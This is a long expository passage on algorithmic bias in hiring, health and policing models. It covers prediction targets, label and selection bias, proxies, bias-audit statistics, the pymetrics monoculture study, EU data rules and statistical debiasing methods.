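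### What the model predicts

A model can only predict a quantity that somebody has recorded, which developers call the target. The target is seldom exactly what the deployer wants to know, and the choice of target affects which applicants do well. Using length of service as the target, for example, may count against women who left to look after children.

The best-known case of a badly chosen target comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that health systems use to find patients for a programme of extra nursing and appointments. The algorithm scores patients using the previous year's insurance claims and does not use race. At the hospital studied, patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically, and a score above the 55th percentile prompted the patient's doctor to consider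 enrolling them.

The researchers compared how ill patients with the same score were, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and white patients 3.8. Blood pressure, blood sugar and other test results also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients being swapped were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

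The algorithm was biased because it predicted the cost of a patient's care, which its makers used as a measure of medical need. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty in reaching a doctor, lower trust in the health system and differences in how doctors treat Black patients. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs, so the algorithm roughly met a common standard of fairness, called calibration, when judged on cost, but it failed that standard when judged on illness.

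To isolate the effect of the prediction target, the researchers trained three new models on the same hospital's data and changed only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Target | Black share of these patients | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
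| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those the model selected. The model became better at finding sick patients and worse at finding expensive ones, which is a loss only if the programme exists mainly to save money.

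The researchers took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. By its count, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health with cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The manufacturer could evidently have removed most of the bias at any time with its existing data and methods, but it had not known about it. Predicting cost was normal in the industry, and customers who wanted to control spending probably had little reason to question it.

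Other deployers can check for a bad target in the same way, by taking people with equal scores and comparing the groups on a second measure closer to the real goal.

### Past decisions as correct answers

A model with a sensible target can still be biased if the people who recorded the outcomes were biased. The recorded outcome for each person is a label, and the fitting procedure treats every label as correct. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) uses "label bias" for any systematic error in measuring the outcome of interest, which includes both using medical costs to measure illness and relying on records distorted by prejudice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the example of an employer who judges applicants' reliability by references from former managers. If those managers called women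 unreliable after absences they would have overlooked in men, the employer's model will also rate women as less reliable.

Suppose 40 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women at a firm do good work, but their managers rate 40 of the men and only 30 of the women as good. A model that reproduced these ratings perfectly would appear 100% accurate while underrating ten good women. Testing it on held-back records would not expose the problem, because the same managers wrote those too. More records would only make the model copy the managers more closely. Random mistakes in the ratings do less damage because they tend to cancel out. Developers who train language models on people's ratings of answers run a similar risk.

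The remedy is a better label, such as measured output, or a second rating by someone who doesn't know whose work it is. If collecting better labels for everyone costs too much, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting them for a sample, which is enough to check a model even if it is too small to train one.

Rejected job applicants and loan applicants have no label, which researchers call the selective labels problem. If recruiters never invited anyone with a two-year gap in employment, the records contain no successful employee with such a gap, so the model has no evidence that the recruiters were wrong. The problem affects testing as well as training. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which tests on approved borrowers misrepresented how accurate and fair lending algorithms were for all applicants. A developer can replace the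 missing labels with predicted outcomes, but *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that these predictions can amplify existing biases.

Another remedy is to select some of the people about whom the records are least informative. *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) tested this on applications for consulting, finance and data science jobs at a large American firm, comparing the firm's recruiters with two models. A standard model picked the applicants with the highest estimated chance of being hired if interviewed. An exploring model also favored applicants whose estimates were more uncertain. For example, it would prefer an applicant with an estimate of 28%, give or take 15 points, to one with 30%, give or take 5. If the firm had interviewed an applicant that a model picked, the model added the outcome to its data.

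| Who selects | Black or Hispanic share of those selected | Share of those selected whom the firm would hire |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Standard model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

The standard model was much better than the recruiters at finding people the firm would hire, but it cut the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those selected by more than half. The exploring model's success rate was five points lower than the standard model's, and its share of Black and Hispanic applicants was nearly six times as high.

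These results are estimates, since nobody knows how applicants the firm never interviewed would have done. Li and colleagues inferred their outcomes from similar applicants who did get interviews, which would mislead if screeners had noticed merits the data did not record. To check, they used the firm's random assignment of résumés to screeners. If screeners had been good at spotting unrecorded merits, the few applicants strict screeners let through should have done better than the many lenient screeners let through, but they did not. A remaining weakness is that the study defines success as getting hired, so any bias in the firm's interviews carries over into the measure.

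An employer can also explore without a special algorithm. The economist Sarah Bana, whom Smith (2026) interviewed for *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, advises employers to let a random subset of applicants past the first stage and see how they fare. This requires a few extra interviews, but a court would find it much harder to release defendants at random.

### Who is in the data

A model may also work badly for a group because the developer had too few examples of its members, as happened with darker-skinned people in commercial face analysis. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested tools that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The tools were wrong about up to 35% of darker-skinned women and fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men. Darker-skinned women were doubly affected because the training photographs also included too few women.

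The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that "representative" data can mean two things. The data may match the population, or they may contain enough members of every group for the model to be equally reliable for each. If a group makes up 2% of a country, a collection of 10,000 faces that matches the population has only 200 from that group. A developer who wants equal accuracy may have to collect far more faces from that group.

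To test whether more examples would help, the developer can train the model with half of the group's examples and then with all of them. If the errors fall sharply, the group probably has too few examples, but if they hardly change, the cause is probably something else. For instance, some researchers traced errors on women's faces to the use of celebrity photographs. Famous women tend to wear more make-up than other women, and the models had learned to rely on make-up as a sign of being female, a problem that adding more celebrities would not have solved.

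Collecting good data on minorities can also be risky. Alice Xiang, a researcher on AI fairness, describes one attempt in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?* In 2018, IBM released a diverse set of faces from the photo site Flickr so that researchers could check their models for bias. IBM was then sued under an Illinois privacy law for using people's biometric data without proper consent. Microsoft and Google were sued under the same law for using the set, and IBM withdrew it. Other Flickr collections that weren't designed to reduce bias stayed online and drew no lawsuits.

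Face recognition, which matches a photograph to a known person, has had similar disparities. In 2019, the US standards agency NIST tested 189 algorithms from 99 vendors. According to the trade site ID Tech, some were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. Software used by police still had large gaps in 2025. Quinn's *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias* reports that Britain's National Physical Laboratory tested the software that searches the Police National Database and found false match rates of 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people.

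The Home Office responded that it had since tested and bought a new algorithm with "no statistically significant" bias, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. If so, it could remove a gap of more than a hundredfold by buying a better product. But buyers can't assume that a new product will be less biased. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that differences between groups persist in NIST's latest results, even though the best-performing algorithms have changed.

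### Why deleting the race or sex column fails

The health algorithm was biased even though it did not use race, and the version that removed 84% of the bias did not use race either. As with Ted's screener, other information can reveal a person's group, sometimes in ways that are hard to spot.

A hypothetical town has a north and a south postcode, with a school in each. An employer there gets 1,000 applications, half from group A and half from group B, and both groups are spread evenly across the two postcodes. As children, most applicants in group A went to the school near their home, but a bus scheme took most of those in group B to the one across town.

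| Postcode | School | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | North | 225 | 25 |
| North | South | 25 | 225 |
| South | North | 25 | 225 |
| South | South | 225 | 25 |

Each postcode and each school has 250 applicants from each group, so neither postcode nor school alone indicates a person's group. Together they identify it correctly nine times out of ten. A developer who checked each column separately for links to group membership would find none.

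Now suppose recruiters used to invite 60% of group A and 30% of group B, with no good reason for the difference. The developer deletes the group column and fits a model to their decisions, and school is the only remaining résumé detail that helps predict them. In the records, 57% of applicants who went to the nearer school were invited, compared with 33% of those who travelled across town. If the tool invites everyone whose estimated chance is above 50%, it will invite everyone from the nearer school and no one who travelled across town. That means inviting 450 of the 500 people in group A and 50 of the 500 in group B, or 90% and 10%, compared with the recruiters' 60% and 30%.

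A model that only adds up points for each column would miss this pattern, but many common methods can combine columns. Real applications also contain far more than two columns of data, and the researchers Smith interviewed suspect that even how people play games in a hiring test can be a proxy for race. Li and colleagues found that hiding race, ethnicity and sex from their exploring model mainly led it to select more Asian and fewer white applicants. It still selected more Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters had.

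A developer might instead delete everything that correlates with group membership. But if a job requires a licence that fewer women hold, the licence is a proxy for sex and also shows who can legally do the work. Experience, qualifications and test scores also usually differ somewhat between groups, and removing them all would leave little to judge anyone by. *The long road to fairer algorithms* (Kusner and Loftus, 2020) describes this as a hard choice between removing all the data and keeping biased data.

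A narrower rule would remove a proxy only if it predicts the outcome just because it reveals group membership. Graduation from a women's college might be an example, if nothing about the teaching there explains the link with the outcome. The rule would allow postcodes in lending, since a postcode also reflects income. Some philosophers would still object to postcodes because past housing discrimination helped create the link between postcode and race.

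Zanger-Tishler and colleagues offer a more practical test for cases of label bias. They propose dropping an input if, among people whose other inputs are the same, it is linked to a higher recorded outcome but a lower real one, or the reverse. For example, suppose police detect half of all offences in one district and a fifth in another. Two arrests then suggest about four offences in the first district and ten in the second. But heavier policing also makes a new arrest likelier in the first district, so a model that predicts arrests may give a higher score to the person there, who probably offended less. Leaving out the district would make the model worse at predicting arrests but better at predicting crime.

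The researchers also applied this idea to a synthetic version of the health data, keeping cost as the target. A model with 150 inputs, including past spending and demographics, found fewer high-need patients than one with 128 inputs about current health alone. The smaller model also enrolled more Black patients, whatever the size of the programme. The test is difficult to use because developers seldom observe the real outcome and have to make an assumption about it. If people in the heavily policed district offend more than their records suggest, dropping the district makes crime forecasts worse.

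### The setting in which people use it

A deployer can create or worsen a disparity without changing the model. Face recognition software gives each possible match a score, and the police set the threshold a score must reach to count as a match. In 2023, the National Physical Laboratory tested the system used by London's Metropolitan Police. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that false matches became more common at lower thresholds, where they affected significantly more Black people than white or Asian people. The disparities found in the national database in 2025 also came from a test at a lower threshold.

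UK police forces successfully lobbied to use a national facial recognition search that they knew was biased. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the forces had complained that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The bias persisted because the police preferred a looser search that gave them more leads, even though much of the harm falls on the people it wrongly identifies.

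Deployers often rely on staff to catch a system's mistakes, but this may achieve little. In the health programme, doctors made the final decision for many patients, and 19.2% of the people who enrolled were Black. Picking at random among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, which is close enough for the difference to be due to chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%. Staff can also reject good advice. *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems* (Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung, 2020) cites a child welfare service whose caseworkers overrode an improved risk tool more often than was justified. Testing the model alone will miss this kind of bias, so a deployer has to compare the groups at each step from the score to the final decision.

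### Whether the data merely mirror the world

One defence of a biased model is that its data merely mirror an unequal world, so the fault lies outside the model. Xiang also uses the mirror metaphor, though not to excuse bias, and argues that even a perfect mirror would often show something unflattering. Some disparities do originate outside the model. Black Americans have less wealth and income on average than white Americans, so an accurate forecast of who will repay a loan may give them lower average scores even if it ignores race. In that case the bank has no mislabelled data to correct, and no change to its model will close the wealth gap.

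The comparison fails because a developer can produce very different results from the same world. The three health models used the same hospital's data, but the Black share of the patients they ranked highest ranged from 14.1% to 26.7%, depending on what each model was built to predict. Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, argues that accuracy is always relative to an output that somebody chose. A developer who calls a model accurate therefore has to explain what it predicts accurately and why that is the right thing to predict. Records also leave out much of the world, including good applicants whom nobody interviewed. Models can also exaggerate differences in the records, as when invitation rates of 60% and 30% became 90% and 10%.

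Even when the data are accurate, the deployer decides how to use them. If past discrimination left a family poor, a bank that refuses them a loan because of their low income adds to the effects of that discrimination. The philosopher Deborah Hellman calls this compounding injustice and argues that it gives the bank a moral reason to act differently, although other reasons, such as the risk that the family will default, may outweigh it. The bank could still offer a smaller loan or consider the family's record of paying rent.

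## Measuring bias in a system in use

An employer can check how a hiring tool has treated each group by counting its past decisions and comparing the results. This comparison is the core of a bias audit, and the arithmetic takes minutes once the records are in order. But one auditor may find serious disparities where another, sorting the same records differently, finds none. Many records also don't show which group an applicant belongs to.

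### The steps of an audit

The auditor first chooses which decision to measure. Hiring involves several, such as the tool's recommendation, the recruiter's invitation and the manager's offer, and each can have its own disparity. The auditor must also define which results count as favourable. If a tool marks applicants green, yellow or red, and recruiters open the yellow files only when they run out of green ones, counting yellow as a pass could hide harm caused by the tool.

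The auditor next finds out which group each applicant belongs to, usually from a voluntary question on the application form, and then calculates selection rates and impact ratios. The screener in the first section invited 50% of the 60 applicants from group A and 37.5% of the 40 from group B. Its impact ratio was 0.75, so it failed the four-fifths rule.

In a pool of 100 people, though, a gap of that size could be luck. Auditors commonly check this with a two-sample z-test, which compares the gap with those that chance would tend to produce if the tool favoured neither group. Write s₁ and s₂ for the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ for the numbers of applicants, and p for the selection rate of both groups together:

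p = (s₁n₁ + s₂n₂) / (n₁ + n₂)

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

The denominator of the second formula is the typical size of a chance gap. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96, because chance alone would produce a gap that large, in either direction, only about one time in twenty. For the screener, p is 0.45 and a typical chance gap is 0.102, so z is 0.125/0.102, or about 1.2, and the employer can't rule out chance. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, z would be 3.9, and chance would be a very poor explanation.

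A statistically significant gap may still be small. If a tool passes 50% of 10,000 men and 48% of 10,000 women, z is 2.8 but the impact ratio is 0.96. Adverse impact under the US guidelines therefore requires both a ratio below 0.8 and a statistically significant gap. As a result, an employer with few applicants may never show adverse impact, however biased its tool, because its numbers are too small for the test to rule out chance.

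The auditor then breaks the results down by job and by combinations of traits, such as race and sex. The report should list the number of applicants who did not state their group, the jobs with too few applicants to test, and the decisions the audit did not cover.

### How pooling misleads

Suppose a vendor's tool screens applicants for two jobs, with 100 applicants from each of two groups for each job.

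| | Group X recommended | Group Y recommended | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 30 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.50 | 4.3 |
| Job B | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.63 | 4.4 |
| Both jobs | 110 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 1.00 | 0 |

The tool fails the four-fifths rule by a wide margin in each job, and neither gap is plausibly due to chance. But both groups have a selection rate of 55% when the jobs are combined, so an auditor who looks only at the combined figures will report no disparity. Applicants from group X are still at a disadvantage for job A, because their group's higher selection rate in job B benefits only the people who apply for that job.

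Pooling can also create a disparity that no single job has. Suppose that job C's tool recommends 20% of each group and job D's recommends 60% of each. If 80 of 100 applicants from group X apply for job C and the rest for job D, while group Y does the reverse, the tools recommend 28 people from group X and 52 from group Y. The pooled ratio is 0.54, although each tool recommends the same share of both groups. The employer may still want to find out why more of group X applies for the job with the lower rate, but adjusting the tools would be the wrong response.

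Breaking the results down means running many tests, and some will wrongly find bias. If a test wrongly flags one fair job in twenty, an auditor who checks a hundred fair jobs will get about five false alarms. A common remedy is the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which uses the p-value from each test. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit that rises with its rank.

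With ten jobs, the limits are 0.005 for the smallest p-value, 0.010 for the next, and so on up to 0.050. The auditor finds the largest p-value within its limit and flags that job and every job ranked before it. If the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.030 and 0.040, and the others are above 0.05, an uncorrected test flags five jobs but the correction leaves three. The correction is designed to keep the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results to 5%.

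### One vendor and 156 employers

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, checked whether pooling had concealed disparities in a real system. They obtained records from pymetrics, which screens job applicants for large employers. The records cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. According to Fortune (2026), this is the most comprehensive independent study of hiring algorithms so far.

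Applicants to a pymetrics client play 12 or 16 short online games that pymetrics designed to measure traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed, trust and planning. Pymetrics trained a model for a client by using the game results of at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role as positive examples and random profiles from its database as negative ones. The model scores each applicant from 0 to 1. The study counts a score above 0.5 as a recommendation, and the models recommended 58.2% of applicants to the average position. Bommasani and colleagues treat the rest as rejected, because the average position drew 2,404 applications and recruiters could not have read them all.

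The system avoids some familiar sources of bias because its models use no names or résumés. The vendor, pymetrics, also aimed to debias every model it produced. In a study that pymetrics paid for, outside researchers inspected seven models and found that the training process constrained them to avoid adverse impact. The vendor's published figures, which pooled its applications, showed no disparity that would call for scrutiny.

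Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled the data. Black applicants had the lowest rate among the four largest groups, but their rate was still 90% of that for white applicants. They then tested each position separately, as the US guidelines do for ordinary employers, and applied the Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

| Group | Pooled recommendation rate | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Share of the group's applications sent to those positions |
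|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

Without the correction, the number of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants rises from 82 to 136, or 17.6% of those tested. The researchers prefer the corrected figure for describing the system as a whole, but note that the uncorrected figure may matter just as much for enforcing the law, because a regulator may investigate employers one at a time.

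The last column counts applications, and a person can make more than one. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, gives the share of Black applicants affected as 26%. But in the paper, 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one position with adverse impact against them. Popular positions account for much of the problem, as fewer than a quarter of the flagged positions received 80% of the affected applications from Black applicants.

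The researchers also estimated how many recommendations the affected groups missed. For example, if the system recommends 60% of a position's most favoured group and 40% of its 500 Black applicants, the shortfall is 100 recommendations. Across the flagged positions, these shortfalls total 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants.

Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, explained the masking to Smith with the example of a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs, and said this was "roughly the pattern we found". But large reversals like the one between jobs A and B must have been rare, since only four positions in the paper had adverse impact against white applicants. More often, it seems, the many positions with a small gap hid those with a large one. Even sorting positions by occupation was usually too coarse to reveal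 the large gaps. Across 34 management positions, for example, Black applicants had an overall impact ratio of 0.87, but five of the positions had adverse impact against them.

Adverse impact was rare when applicants were grouped by sex alone, occurring against women in 1.75% of the positions tested and against men in 0.1%. When applicants were grouped by both race and sex, Black women sent 43.8% of their applications to positions with adverse impact against Black women. Part of the increase from 25.9% may come from the method, which compares each group with the group that has the highest selection rate. That top rate tends to rise as an auditor creates more groups, partly by luck, which lowers every other group's ratio to it.

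None of this establishes why the disparities arose. The games may be a proxy for race, as Bana suspects. One game measures appetite for risk by having players pump up balloons that may pop, and somebody who has been poor may play more cautiously than somebody who hasn't. The choice of positive examples may also matter, because a model that selects people who play like the current staff could reproduce any lack of diversity among that staff.

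It is also unclear why pymetrics's debiasing did not prevent the disparities. The failure may have been technical, since a model can pass a fairness check on one set of people and fail on later applicants. But pymetrics already had the scores and the reported races, so it could have run the position-by-position test itself. Its pooled figures gave neither the company nor its customers much reason to look further. Bana had expected pymetrics to be an example of best practice, and it did more than most vendors by giving independent researchers its data without the power to veto their findings.

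Bommasani and colleagues could not test whether the scores predicted job performance, because they had no measure of how good the applicants were or how well the people hired did their jobs. A high score meant that an applicant played like the employees the client had chosen as examples, which may or may not indicate good work. An employer could therefore argue that a test with adverse impact is still justified because it picks better staff. The researchers also could not tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers as well, so the findings are grounds for an investigation but do not prove that anyone broke the law.

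The findings have other limits. Some clients divided recommendations into three or five tiers, and nobody outside those firms knows how recruiters used the tiers. Many applicants lived outside the United States, and for them the four-fifths rule is only a benchmark. The data end in 2022, and tools that use language models to read résumés or interview people may behave quite differently.

### Rejected by everyone

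Bommasani and colleagues also asked whether the same person is rejected everywhere when many firms use the same vendor, a situation researchers call algorithmic monoculture. They call this outcome systemic rejection, and an audit of a single employer can't detect it.

Some people will be rejected from every job they apply for by chance, so the researchers needed a baseline. Suppose someone applies for three jobs whose tools reject 50%, 40% and 30% of applicants. If the decisions are independent, the chance of three rejections is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 6%. The researchers calculated this chance for each applicant, using the rejection rates of the jobs they had applied for, and averaged the results.

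The observed rates were well above the baseline. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation, compared with about 3% if the four decisions had been independent at the average rejection rate of 41.8%. Among people who applied for ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, compared with almost nobody under the same assumption. The result for four applications is more reliable because it comes from 35,712 people. Only 522 people applied for ten positions, so the 4% represents about 21 people.

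The researchers found 42 models in use at more than one company, so anyone who applied to two companies with the same model was bound to get the same score. But few people did. The more common cause of matching outcomes seems to be that different models gave similar weight to the same game results, which pymetrics stored and reused for 330 days.

For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues used an experiment by the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, who sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large American companies between 2019 and 2021. Some of these companies probably used screening software, but not all from the same vendor. Bommasani and colleagues treated résumés with the same name and other key traits as one applicant. Among applicants who made four applications, 28.9% heard back from nobody, compared with the 33.3% expected if the outcomes were independent.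 For fifteen applications, the figures were 1.9% and 1.6%. Across all numbers of applications, a statistical test found no reliable difference between the observed and expected rates.

This comparison is weaker evidence of monoculture's effect than it appears. Kline and colleagues designed their résumés to be equally appealing to employers, apart from the traits under study, but real applicants differ in ability. Ten careful recruiters working separately might all reject the same weak candidate. The pymetrics data would then show more systemic rejection than the experiment even if monoculture had no effect. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that their lack of data on applicants' quality affects this finding, though it does not affect the finding of adverse impact.

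The researchers tested whether people could avoid systemic rejection, meaning rejection from every position they apply to, by applying more widely. They had pymetrics run 495 of its models on a random sample of applicants and got usable results for 939. The least successful applicant passed 52 models, but people don't apply for every job. When the researchers assumed that applicants chose among positions linked to their real choices through shared applicants, it took 25 applications to bring systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

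Some researchers doubt that any of this is a reason to object to monoculture. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that if the numbers of jobs and candidates are fixed, the same number of people end up without a job whether or not firms share an algorithm. Even if every firm ranks the candidates the same way, a firm that hires its favourite leaves the runner-up for the next firm, so rejection by one firm need not mean rejection by all.

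They illustrate the point with three candidates and two firms that hire one person each. If the firms share a random ranking, there are six possible orders, and a given candidate comes last in two of them, so the chance of missing out is one in three. If each firm has its own random ranking, there are 36 combinations, and the candidate misses out in 12, which is again one in three.

The same uncertainty applies to whole groups. If every algorithm is so biased that it ranks all the members of some group at the bottom, a shared algorithm is more likely to shut out an entire group than a mixture of algorithms. If no algorithm is that biased, only the mixture can shut out an entire group, through an unlucky combination of choices. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that monoculture does not clearly increase the risk. They also think it is a mistake to value passing the first screen in itself, since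 it usually does little for a person who doesn't get the job.

This is a good reason not to read the pymetrics results as a rise in unemployment. The study counted recommendations, and someone else presumably took each job that a rejected applicant missed. But it matters who misses out and for how long. Hedden and Raghavan consider the objection that applicants cannot improve their chances if a central platform scores them permanently, and dismiss it as aimed at a caricature. Pymetrics came fairly close to that caricature, because someone who played badly once would have taken the same results to every client for 330 days, with no chance to practise and try again.

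Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously a different objection, that monoculture wastes information. In their simulations, firms with separate estimates of each candidate hired better people than firms that shared one equally accurate estimate. A shared tool that averaged all the separate estimates did better still, though Hedden and Raghavan doubt anyone could build one cheaply. Firms with separate estimates also learned more over time about candidates others had overlooked.

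They also argue that a single algorithm may make discrimination easier to find and remove, because an auditor can trace the outcomes to one source. The pymetrics study partly supports this, since one set of records was enough to check positions at 156 employers. But the employers could not have found systemic rejection in their own files, because those files don't show what happened to an applicant elsewhere. The vendor could, but outsiders can do so only if the vendor gives them access to its records. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their results will discourage other vendors from granting access.

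### Finding out who belongs to which group

Auditing a system for racial bias requires data on people's race, which pymetrics lacked for 59.8% of applicants. Partly for this reason, the researchers could test only 772 of the 1,746 positions for adverse impact against Black applicants. They could not tell whether the other 974 had disparities.

Some of the gaps arose because each client decided whether pymetrics could ask applicants about their background. When a client refused, it was much harder to calculate an impact ratio for its positions. The client may have had good reasons, such as already collecting the data itself, but an employer that fears a lawsuit also has an obvious motive not to ask.

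Where employers do ask, applicants can decline. Some may not trust a company to keep their race from the people who decide. These refusals can distort the results if successful and unsuccessful applicants answer at different rates. Suppose a tool recommends 60% of group A and 40% of group B, a ratio of 0.67. Group B has 500 applicants, so 200 are recommended and 300 are not. If 60% of the successful applicants state their group but only 40% of the others do, the auditor sees 120 successes and 120 failures, a rate of 50%. If group A's answers are not skewed in the same way, the measured ratio is 0.83 and the tool passes.

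Bommasani and colleagues expect their figures to understate the total harm, because the figures exclude people who did not state their race and positions with fewer than 30 people who did. That is reasonable for the number of people affected, but less certain for the impact ratios, which missing answers could raise or lower.

An auditor who lacks applicants' self-reported race might infer it from names and addresses. Bommasani and colleagues did not have applicants' names and chose to rely only on what people had reported. Wrong guesses mix the groups and make their results look more alike. If the groups are the same size and the guess is wrong for a quarter of each, true selection rates of 60% and 40% appear as 55% and 45%. The ratio of the lower rate to the higher rises from 0.67 to 0.82, so a tool that fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass it. People may also object to a company labelling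 them by race without asking, particularly if they had declined to report it.

Privacy law also restricts the collection of such data. The European Union gives extra protection to special categories of personal data, which include ethnic origin, health and political opinions, but not sex or age. Companies have therefore had reason to worry that testing for racial bias could be unlawful. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July 2026, addresses this by adding Article 4a to the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The article replaces a narrower provision that let only developers of high-risk systems, which include hiring tools, use special categories of data to detect and correct bias. It extends that permission to deployers of high-risk systems and to developers and deployers of other AI systems.

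The permission is an exception that applies only when the use is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The company must limit re-use of the data, protect them with measures such as replacing names with codes, and control who can see them. No other party may receive or access the data. The company must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first, and it must record why it needed them.

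These safeguards respond to a real concern. *AI Omnibus deal*, by the digital-rights network EDRi, accepts that detecting bias matters but warns that the exception could make highly sensitive data a normal part of AI development. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection authorities had asked in January 2026 that such uses remain strictly necessary and clearly limited.

But some of the conditions make audits harder. A vendor that relied on Article 4a apparently could not give applicants' ethnic data to university researchers, as pymetrics did, and would need another legal basis to share them, such as explicit consent. An employer could still compare the vendor's scores with its own records of ethnicity, but only for its own positions. Because the data must be deleted, an employer that wants to repeat the audit after a later change may also have to ask new applicants for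 their ethnicity.

Article 4a states that the extended permission does not oblige anyone to look for bias. Developers of high-risk systems will have a separate duty to examine their data for bias, but according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, the rules for the category that covers hiring tools apply only from 2 December 2027. European employers can no longer say that EU law rules out testing how their screening tools treat ethnic minorities, but until then the AI Act does not require anyone to run the test.

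## Correcting scoring and ranking models

When an audit finds a disparity that the employer can't justify, the best remedy is often a better target or better labels. If neither is available, or some disparity remains after these changes, the developer can correct the model statistically by changing the training data, the training objective or the decision rule.

Suppose an employer's old records cover 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. Recruiters invited 500 people from group A and 360 from group B. A screener trained on these records selects at the same rates, 50% and 36%, so its impact ratio is 0.72.

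### Three places to intervene

A developer who changes the data usually does so by reweighting, which makes some past records count for more than others when the developer fits the model. Each record gets this weight:

weight = (group's share of all records × outcome's share of all records) / share of records with both

The numerator is the share of records that would combine that group and that outcome if the two were unrelated. Group A makes up half of the records and 43% of all applicants got an invitation, so invited members of group A would make up 21.5% of the records if group and invitation were unrelated. They actually make up 25%, so each gets a weight of 21.5/25 = 0.86.

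| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, invited | 500 | 0.86 | 430 |
| Group A, rejected | 500 | 1.14 | 570 |
| Group B, invited | 360 | 1.19 | 430 |
| Group B, rejected | 640 | 0.89 | 570 |

In the weighted records, both groups have an invitation rate of 43%. The developer needs to know the group of everyone in the training data but not of new applicants. Reweighting usually narrows the gap but often doesn't close it, because it balances the records but not the model's decisions. If experience predicts invitations in both groups and group B has less of it, the model will still give group B lower scores on average.

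Constrained training changes what the fitting procedure tries to achieve. An ordinary procedure minimises prediction error, and the developer can add a penalty for the gap between the groups:

quantity to minimise = prediction error + λ × gap in selection rates

The developer chooses λ, which sets how much the gap matters. Suppose one model has an error of 0.20 and a gap of 0.14, while another has an error of 0.21 and a gap of 0.05. With λ at 0.05, the totals are 0.207 and 0.2125, so the procedure selects the first model. With λ at 0.2, they are 0.228 and 0.220, so it selects the second. A developer can also reject any model whose gap exceeds a fixed limit. In a variant called adversarial debiasing, developers train a second model to predict each person's group from the first model's output, and they penalize the first model when those predictions are accurate.

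These methods also need group membership only during training. When they fail, it is usually because the gap closes on the training data but not on new people. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) describes a review of such methods for image recognition, where large models fit their training data almost perfectly. None of the reviewed methods had used fresh data to determine error rates, and most narrowed the gap by making the model miss more true cases in every group.

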